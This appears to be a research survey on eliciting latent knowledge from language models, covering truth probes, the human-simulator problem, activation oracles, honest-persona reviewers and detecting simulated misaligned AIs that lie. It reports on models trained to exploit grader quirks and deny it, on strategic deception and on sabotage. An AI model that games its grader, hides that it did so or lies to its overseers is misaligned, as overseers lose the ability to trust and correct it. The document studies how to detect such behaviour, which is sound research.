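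Several other methods did better by using the untrusted data, which has measurements but no labels for the truth. One trains a probe to recognize examples whose measurements disagree, such as a vault that passes the hardness check but whose description doesn't mention a diamond. Such disagreement is a sign of partial tampering, and the model may represent a fake similarly even when the fake passes every check. This method did best on the stories, but still far worse than a probe trained on the true outcomes, which was almost perfect.

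Another method finds the direction that separates untrusted programs that pass every check from those that don't, erases it from the activations, and then trains a probe on the trusted programs. The two-feature example shows how this could work. In the diamond data, about one in five of the untrusted programs that pass every check are fakes. Programs that pass would then average 0.6 on truth and 3 on the simulator feature, and the rest would average −1 and −3. Erasing the difference between these averages, (1.6, 6), leaves roughly the direction (1, −0.27), along which a real diamond scores +0.2 and a fake −1.8. If the untrusted data contained no fakes, the direction to erase would be (2, 6), and nothing would be left to tell the trusted programs apart.

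On the diamond programs, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in their summary that these methods came close to the performance of a probe trained on the true outcomes, but they write in their main text that the methods did not. On the benchmark's most realistic task, judging whether a function is correct when all its tests pass, no method came close to the performance of such a probe.

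These methods rely on clues that a shared human belief may not provide. Partial tampering makes the measurements contradict each other, but people who hold a misconception will usually give the same wrong answer however you ask. The erasure method also needs a record of the simulator's wrong answers. Developers could collect people's opinions for this, but they would need opinions on questions where the model knows better than people do, and they don't know which questions those are.

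### New topics, prompts and models

If a probe trained on easy statements learns to detect truth, it should also work on other kinds of statement. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple facts did better on a broad set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in different directions, and that transfer worked only between probes that were aligned.

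Some of the disagreement comes from which layers researchers probe and which statements they test. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between the fourth and tenth layers they got negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backward. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would fail in the same way. Probes in the middle layers handled negation but still did worse on statements that took several steps to check, such as a sum with three operations or a count of how many cities on a list are in Germany.

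This weakness matters for eliciting knowledge because the facts people most want from a capable model are often ones it has to work out. It means that near-perfect accuracy on easy facts is weak evidence of accuracy on hard ones, even when no misconception is involved. The weakness isn't evidence for the human simulator in particular, since a person would struggle with the same sums.

Training on more varied statements helps. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on every kind of truth in their tests, including lies told to please a user, did well on all of them. So a general direction existed even where probes trained on one kind did not find it. But steering a small Llama model along this general direction slightly weakened its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened it. The model may not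 use the general direction, even though that direction predicts truth.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on data where truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one test, the prompt said that a character named Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. An AUC of 1 means the probe's scores match the facts, and 0 means they match Nora's beliefs. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on easy statements about cities and Spanish words scored 0.62, and a version adapted to conversations scored 0.79.

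The two probes did much worse on a test of obedience. The prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong answer was in square ones. The probes scored 0.07 and 0.11, so they almost always rated the wrong answer as truer. That is understandable, because in ordinary training data a chat model's true answers are also the ones that follow its instructions.

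The researchers fixed the probe by adding conflict cases. They kept the easy statements, but in a third of the training examples the prompt ordered the model to answer incorrectly, while the labels still followed the facts. The new probe scored 1.00 on all three of their conflict tests. It also scored 0.98 when both true answers and a character's false ones followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The two older versions had scored 0.61 and 0.89 on that test. In the two-feature example, a third would be too few conflict cases for a difference-of-means probe, but this probe used logistic regression.

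The researchers acknowledge that perfect scores were to be expected, because the tests used the same conflicts that the training data had trained the probe to resolve. They also found signs of conflicts they had not identified. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but 0.17 on the role-playing answers. More important here, the training data contained no conflicts between the truth and what the people writing the labels believed. Every conflict was between a fact that everyone knows and an instruction or a role.

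Little is known about whether probes work on stronger models. Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered a larger share of the gap on more capable models, up to 12 billion parameters. Von Klinski and colleagues found that the failures on role-playing answers were often worse on two Gemma models than on Llama, and they tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters. Prompts can matter more than any of the choices discussed so far. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) analyzes 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt, the background instructions that the model reads first. A probe that works on one model and prompt therefore has to be tested again on others.

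### Decoders that answer in words

A linear probe gives one number in answer to one question, whereas an *activation oracle* can be asked any question about a model's activations and answers in ordinary language. This makes it the closest thing yet built to the reporter proposed in 2021. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built one in *Activation Oracles* (2025) by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They give the copy a prompt that contains placeholders followed by a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and add activations recorded from the original model to the copy's own activations at the placeholder positions.

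Oracles can report things that the text doesn't contain. In one test, researchers trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. It had never trained on activations from a model with a secret, so it was not repeating what a reader would conclude from the prompt. It also often gave wrong answers with no sign of doubt, because it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

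The training answers are where the simulator could return. The oracles of Karvonen and colleagues learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the instructions a model had been given, such as what tone it was using
- yes-or-no questions from existing data sets, including whether a statement is true
- requests to predict the words before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received

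The answers to the true-or-false questions are human labels on statements that people can check, so a direct translator and a human simulator fit them equally well. An oracle can also simulate people in a way that a linear probe can't, because it is a full language model with everything the original model learned about how people think.

Researchers have already encountered a version of this, which they call *text inversion*. An oracle can infer from the activations what text the model was reading, then answer as any reader of that text would. The human simulator described in 2021 does the same with the camera footage. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call text inversion a major frustration in evaluating oracles and think the earlier training questions rewarded little else.

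They replaced those questions with ones based on a model's written reasoning. Another AI model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle then receives activations from the first part only. On a benchmark where 0 is chance, this change raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.31, and the full set of improvements raised it to 0.44. The new questions make it harder for the oracle to answer as a reader would. But the correct answer is still what the model wrote next, so if the model writes what people expect, the oracle will learn to report that.

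Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking an oracle the same question several times. On the secret-word task, keeping only answers on which at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but discarded four-fifths of the cases. This filters out guesses, but an oracle that simulates a human would give the same wrong answer each time. More training on the model under study is not a reliable remedy either, because it can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026).

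The training answers can also come from a reviewer. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) gave a model a second "honest persona," an add-on to its weights that switches on after the model has answered and reviews what it did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another AI model, wrote the persona's training reviews. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the model was thinking when it misbehaved, so a bad review would teach the persona to guess. They tested the persona on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its grading system and to deny doing so. The persona judged 96% of responses correctly, and some of its reviews named the invented quirk. An ordinary copy of Llama that read the same responses caught only 46% of the bad ones. So the persona was reporting something that the reviewer it learned from could not have known. But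 the model had learned these quirks as facts about its own training, and people had no competing belief about them.

*Natural language autoencoders* use almost no training answers. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and both are trained to bring the copy closer to the original. Anthropic has used them to audit recent Claude models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, it found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on facts that Qwen3-8B had picked up but could not reliably report, such as the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from the descriptions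 of its activations than from the essay itself.

A decoder of this kind has no human answers to imitate, so its training doesn't directly reward simulating a human. But a description can score well without revealing what the model knows, for example by repeating the text the model was reading. Bazzani and Mossing found that some abilities, such as identifying when a book was written, improved early in training and then declined while the reconstructions kept getting better. They suspect that information that helps more in rebuilding the activation replaces information that helps little.

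If so, salience matters here as well. In the two-feature example, leaving truth out of a description adds a squared error of 1 to the rebuilt activation, and leaving out what people think adds 9. A description with room for only one of them would include what people think. Longer descriptions could include both, and nobody has yet checked which one these decoders mention when a model reads a popular misconception.

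## Can the truth be picked out from other truth-like features?

A method that returns only the most prominent feature fails if that feature is the simulator. In 2022 Burns proposed a way around this: list every feature that behaves like truth, then choose from the list. The plan depends on four guesses about future language models that know more than people do:

1. Such a model routinely represents only a handful of truth-like features, meaning features that give consistent answers to a statement and its negation.
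2. A search can list them all. Developers would use something like contrast-consistent search to find one, then look for another that fits about as well but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
3. The list includes whether a statement is actually true.
4. Developers can work out which entry that is without labeled answers.

Burns measured the last step in *bits*. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, which can halve the list of candidates, so choosing among eight takes 3 bits and choosing among 1,024 takes 10. Burns expected to need one to three bits and thought that needing ten would make little difference. By comparison, arbitrary true-or-false labels for 1,000 statements take 1,000 bits.

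Ten questions with known answers can provide the ten bits only if the candidate features disagree about the answers. The truth and the opinion of a well-informed person agree on everything that well-informed people know, so these questions don't help choose between those two features, which is the choice that matters most. The information for that choice has to come from some other difference between them.

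### How long is the list?

Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list of truth-like features would be short, because language models can represent a very large number of features, probably including the beliefs of many other agents. They proved that any yes-or-no property can satisfy the contrast-consistent search loss, so the loss does nothing to keep the list short. In an online discussion of their work, the DeepMind researchers added that some of these features might appear only with a particular prompt. They also saw no objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge was on the list.

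In the 2023 blog post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger tried to count the truth-like features in a language model. Roger ran contrast-consistent search repeatedly on two models, forcing each new probe to be at right angles to the earlier ones, until there were 20 probes. Accuracy fell only slightly along the way. On UnifiedQA, one of the models, it was 92% for the first probe and 91% for the second. Combinations of good probes were often good probes too. If each of the 20 can be in or out of a combination, there are about a million combinations, and choosing one takes 20 bits of information.

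Burns replied that the number of directions matters less than how many of them give different answers. Suppose every true statement sits at the point (1, 1, …, 1) in a 20-dimensional space and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). The 20 coordinates are then perfect probes at right angles to one another, but they all give the same answers, so they amount to one candidate.

Another of Roger's experiments seemed to support Burns. When Roger removed a single direction from the activations, the one running from the average false statement to the average true one, no linear probe could do better than chance. Burns took this as a sign that the model had only one truth-like feature in practice. But a commenter got the same result with artificial data that contained two separate clues to the right answer, so the result may have more to do with linear algebra than with language models. Neither experiment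 compared the probes on questions where popular belief and the truth differ, which is where a simulator would give different answers.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025), a later paper on the geometry of truth, also reports several directions, at right angles to the main truth direction, that can each change a model's judgments of whether statements are true. These directions may represent related properties, such as how certain a claim is or what subject it is about. If so, a search could return several parts of one concept and treat them as competing candidates for truth.

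The plan has an advantage over methods that stop at the first feature they find, and over ensembles, which merge many features into one answer. Even if the simulator is more prominent than the truth, the truth is still on the list as a separate entry. Whether the plan works then depends on how developers choose from the list.

### The confidence test

Burns's test for choosing between the truth and what a person would say relies on people knowing less than the model. Developers would collect questions that a very capable model can answer and people can't. On these, the simulator feature should give probabilities near 0.5, because a person would not know the answer, while the truth feature should be confident. Developers could then pick the feature whose probabilities are far from 0.5, without knowing the answers themselves.

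These invented numbers show the probability that each of three features might give to the correct answer:

| Feature | Easy facts | Popular myths | Facts on which people have no opinion | Facts that even the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| What an ordinary person would say | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What an imaginary, better-informed expert would say | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9, or 0.1 where the expert is wrong | 0.5 |

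Without the correct answers, developers can see only how far the probabilities are from 0.5. On popular myths, the truth and an ordinary person's beliefs are equally far from 0.5, so the test can't separate them. A commenter on Burns's essay made this objection in 2022. People are often confident when they are wrong, especially when they believe they have all the relevant information, like the SmartVault's owner watching footage of a diamond on its pedestal.

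Burns answered that developers can choose the test questions, so they can pick ones on which people have no real opinion. The commenter agreed that this might work. This is a good reply because the questions used to choose the feature don't have to be the ones that developers want answered. They could choose a feature using obscure questions about chemistry and then use it to answer questions about the vault.

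Such questions are hard to find, though, because the model has to know the answers and developers have to be reasonably sure that it does. If the model knows one answer in ten, the truth feature is 0.45 away from 0.5 on a tenth of the questions and at 0.5 on the rest, an average distance of only 0.045. Random error in a probe could easily hide that. People who know nothing about a subject may also lean one way. For example, a person may guess that a vault has no second, hidden alarm because most vaults don't, and an accurate simulator would lean the same way.

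The probabilities are also unreliable. A probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4 has a contrast-consistent search loss of 0.2, since 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.2. Roger found that trained probes sometimes did worse than this on new questions, because they were overconfident and often treated "yes" and "no" as both true or both false. Prominent features also tend to get more extreme probabilities, so a prominent simulator feature could look like the confident one even on questions where people lean only slightly toward one answer.

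A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the model could be uncertain or the probe could be failing to detect what the model knows. Most truth probes assume a single scale from false to true, but *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, averaged over 16 models, the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. If a model represents truth and falsehood partly separately, it could represent a statement as neither true nor false, or as partly both. That difference may matter, but a single number between 0 and 1 hides it.

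The better-informed expert in the table is a more basic problem. A capable model can simulate people who know more than anyone alive, as it would when continuing a novel about a brilliant chemist. The DeepMind researchers pointed out that the simulated agent doesn't have to be human. A model might represent an agent just like itself but wrong only about the point in question, because working out what would follow if you were wrong is a useful way to reason. A feature for that agent's beliefs would give answers as confident as the truth feature's on every question, including the one where the agent is wrong. The confidence test rules out simulations of people who know less than the model, which is the case Burns designed it for, but not simulations of agents that know as much.

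### What a misaligned AI would say

Burns considered a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with its developers'. A model that has read a great deal about dangerous AI systems may represent what such an AI would say. The simulated AI would know as much as the model does and would lie when lying served its aims. On a hard question, its answer would be as confident as the true answer.

Suppose developers have found both features but don't know which is which. The simulated AI lies exactly when the two disagree, so developers can mark those questions without knowing any answers. Burns guessed that lying has to be deliberate, which would mean the simulation keeps track of when it is lying. The developers would then try to predict the disagreements from the representations behind each feature. If one set predicts them better, it belongs to the simulated AI.

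Burns called this a rough sketch and assumed that the simulated AI would not know about the test. Both features are also part of the same model, and it isn't clear which activations belong to which. To simulate a liar well, a model may need to represent the truth and the lie together, and the sign of lying might then be equally easy to read from either feature's activations. A commenter worried that a model that was itself deceptive might not represent the truth at all when questioned, leaving only a simulated person's beliefs to be found.

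*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and also deception that a model never puts into words. But to train and test such probes, researchers need examples that they know to be lies, which requires knowing what the model believes. One set of examples in *Telling FIBS* uses questions about the model itself, such as whether its training accurately reflects human priorities. Nobody had independent answers to these questions, so the researchers counted an answer as honest if it matched what the model, Gemma 27B, chose when asked directly. In 69% of cases, those choices matched the answers that the question writers expected.

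This is a sensible way to define a lie when no better evidence exists, but it would classify a human simulator as honest. If Gemma answered a question about itself by saying what people expect to hear, that answer would count as its belief, and a truthful answer would count as deception.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it is hard to establish what a model believes, which determines whether a false answer is strategic deception or something more like a reflex. A language model's beliefs change easily with context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Burns's proposal avoids some of this difficulty because it uses disagreements between features instead of labeled lies.

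Burns's proposal still assumes that the misaligned AI knows when it is wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues found that this assumption can fail in models that have become misaligned through training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, Llama 3.3 70B defended 56% of the false statements in their test when challenged, and it reasoned from them in 82% of follow-up questions. Its truth feature had also moved, with a cosine similarity of about 0.58 between the truth probes for the original and fine-tuned models. A model that has partly come to represent its falsehoods as true may show little sign of lying. However, Burns had in mind a character simulated inside an otherwise ordinary model, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that ordinary role-play moved the truth feature much less.

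The test would also not help against a human simulator, because it detects deliberate lies, and a simulated person who is sincerely mistaken isn't lying.

### Asking for a better evaluator

If a model is good at simulating evaluators, developers could ask it to simulate a better one. Evaluation-Conditioned Training, the labeling method that Harris and colleagues introduced in August 2026, does this. In the last step, the label names an ideal evaluator who supplied none of the feedback. They describe this step as drawing out the model's latent knowledge of such an evaluator.

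In their arithmetic experiment, the model earned 1 point for rejecting a user's wrong sum and *s* points for accepting it, where *s* was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the label gave its value. The researchers then set the label to 0, so the model had to extrapolate well below the training range.

Accepting a wrong sum earned more than rejecting it when the evaluator was labeled 1.5, but half as much when the evaluator was labeled 0.5. The training data therefore already included evaluators who rewarded honesty more, and the label of 0 only continued the trend. Copies trained without labels accepted 47.9% of wrong sums, more than twice the rate of the labeled copies. Copies trained with shuffled labels, which no longer matched the evaluators, accepted 47.6%, so the improvement came from what the labels meant and not from the extra text. Accuracy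 on all the sums was 51.5% without labels and 73.8% with them.

The political experiment arguably required even less extrapolation, since "UNBIASED" describes a position between the progressive and conservative labels used in training. Training with shuffled labels again did no better than training without labels.

The SmartVault needs a much longer extrapolation. The evaluators in training are all people, or AI systems that people have checked, but developers ask for an evaluator who knows things that no evaluator in training knows. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center worried about how a model would behave when given a label for such an evaluator. Developers can also describe only the faults they know about. They can write that an evaluator gives in too easily to a confident user, but they can't describe a misconception they share with the evaluator.

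If the model's concept of a human evaluator is much more prominent than its concept of the truth, it learns in training to give each evaluator the answer that evaluator would reward. It becomes a human simulator that can simulate different evaluators. Asked to answer for an ideal evaluator, it would probably simulate the most careful and impartial person it can. This would be better than simulating a gullible person, and it would remove errors that come from flattery or political bias. But in the vault example, the model would still report that the diamond is safe, because a careful and impartial person watching the footage would think so.

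### Working backward from the evaluator's beliefs

Another approach leaves the person's mistakes in place and corrects for them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, begin with a 2017 experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and rated it well, so training rewarded the wrong behavior. If developers knew what the raters believed, they could conclude that the raters liked grasping and reward that instead.

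Lang and Forré assume that a person judges something by adding up its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes it. Write ε for the strength of each feature that the person believes is present, λ for the strength that is really there, and R for how much the person likes each feature. Then

feedback = ε · R

true value = λ · R

Developers see the feedback. If they know ε, they can solve for R, and then use R with λ to find what the person would have said with a correct understanding.

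Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented scores. An engineer rates two programs that both work and both contain a security flaw, but notices the flaw only in program A:

| | What is there | What the engineer believes | Engineer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −2 |
| Program B | Works, has a flaw | Works | 3 |

The score for B shows that the engineer gives 3 points for working code. The score for A then implies that the engineer deducts 5 points for a flaw, because 3 − 5 = −2. The true value of B is therefore −2, although the engineer gave it 3. Without A, the feedback would fit any value for a flaw, including a positive one, and a system trained on it might learn to add flaws.

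In general, the person's beliefs across all the examples must cover every combination of features that can really occur. In practice, the person must notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. This condition is much weaker than requiring perfect labels, but it is not met for the kind of tampering that worried Christiano and colleagues most, which no person would ever notice.

Nobody can write down everything an evaluator believes, so Lang and Forré suggest using a language model to simulate the evaluator. Developers would show the model only what the evaluator saw and tell it to think like a typical human evaluator. They would fit a linear probe that predicts the evaluator's scores from the model's activations. Then they would apply the same probe to the model's activations when it has access to everything that happened and isn't given that instruction. Developers could instead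 use an earlier, less capable version of the model as the simulated human. Lang and Forré call this part of the proposal speculative, and they ran no experiments.

The plan works only if the simulated human's blind spots show up in the activations. Lang and Forré note that it is unclear whether telling a model to think like a person changes its representations or only its answers. The role-play results from Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a prompt may not change the representations enough. If the model still represents the flaw in program B while it plays the engineer, the probe cannot distinguish the two programs. It can then do no better than give both the average score of 0.5.

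A prominent human simulator would help with the first step but harm the last one. If the model mostly represents what people would notice even when it isn't told to, program B looks flawless in both steps and the probe gives it 3 points, which is the same mistake the engineer made. The method therefore works best with a model that simulates people when told to and represents the truth otherwise.

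### A second persona

Dietz and colleagues tried to keep training from rewarding human simulation. Their method, Split Personality Training, trains an "honest persona" on written reviews of the main model's behavior. They warn that if someone who saw only the model's response could have written those reviews, the easiest way for the persona to learn would be to simulate that person.

They therefore gave the reviewer information that an outsider would not have. The model did each task twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt meant to bring out misbehavior, such as an instruction not to upset the user whose essay it was judging. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw both responses, knew which prompt had produced each, and wrote the reviews. The persona was trained on these reviews, which covered 11 topics, including flattery, jailbreaks and made-up statistics.

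The main test used the model whose grading had invented quirks. This model might, for example, mention the populations of countries needlessly because it had learned that its grader rewarded this. The persona was 96% accurate, whether or not its training data included topics related to gaming a grader. On a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, the persona was 90.6% accurate on topics it had not been trained on, compared with 81.0% for linear probes.

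Dietz and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the persona's skill was simulation. They paired each response in the test data with the wrong prompt, and the accuracy of a Gemma model trained on its own responses fell by 9.2 points. When they repeated the test with a Gemma model trained on Qwen's responses, accuracy fell by 4.5 points. This second model could not have known what Qwen intended, so any skill it had must have come from clues that an outsider could see. The researchers attribute the other 4.7 points of the first model's drop to knowledge of its own reasoning. By this rough estimate, about half of the effect came from judging as an outsider would.

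In every test case, someone knew the truth. An outside reviewer could not see the quirks, but the people who invented them had a complete answer key. The persona also did very badly at spotting made-up statistics unless it had trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, which would leave the persona nothing to report.

If the simulated reviewer were the more prominent concept, the persona would report only what a reviewer could infer from the text, and it would probably have done no better than the ordinary copy of Llama that read the same responses. The paired prompts penalize that strategy in training, but they give the reviewer extra information only about why the model answered as it did, not about the world. If Claude and the persona's developers all believed that a diamond was still in its vault, the reviews would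 reflect that belief, and a persona that simulated the reviewer would match all of them.
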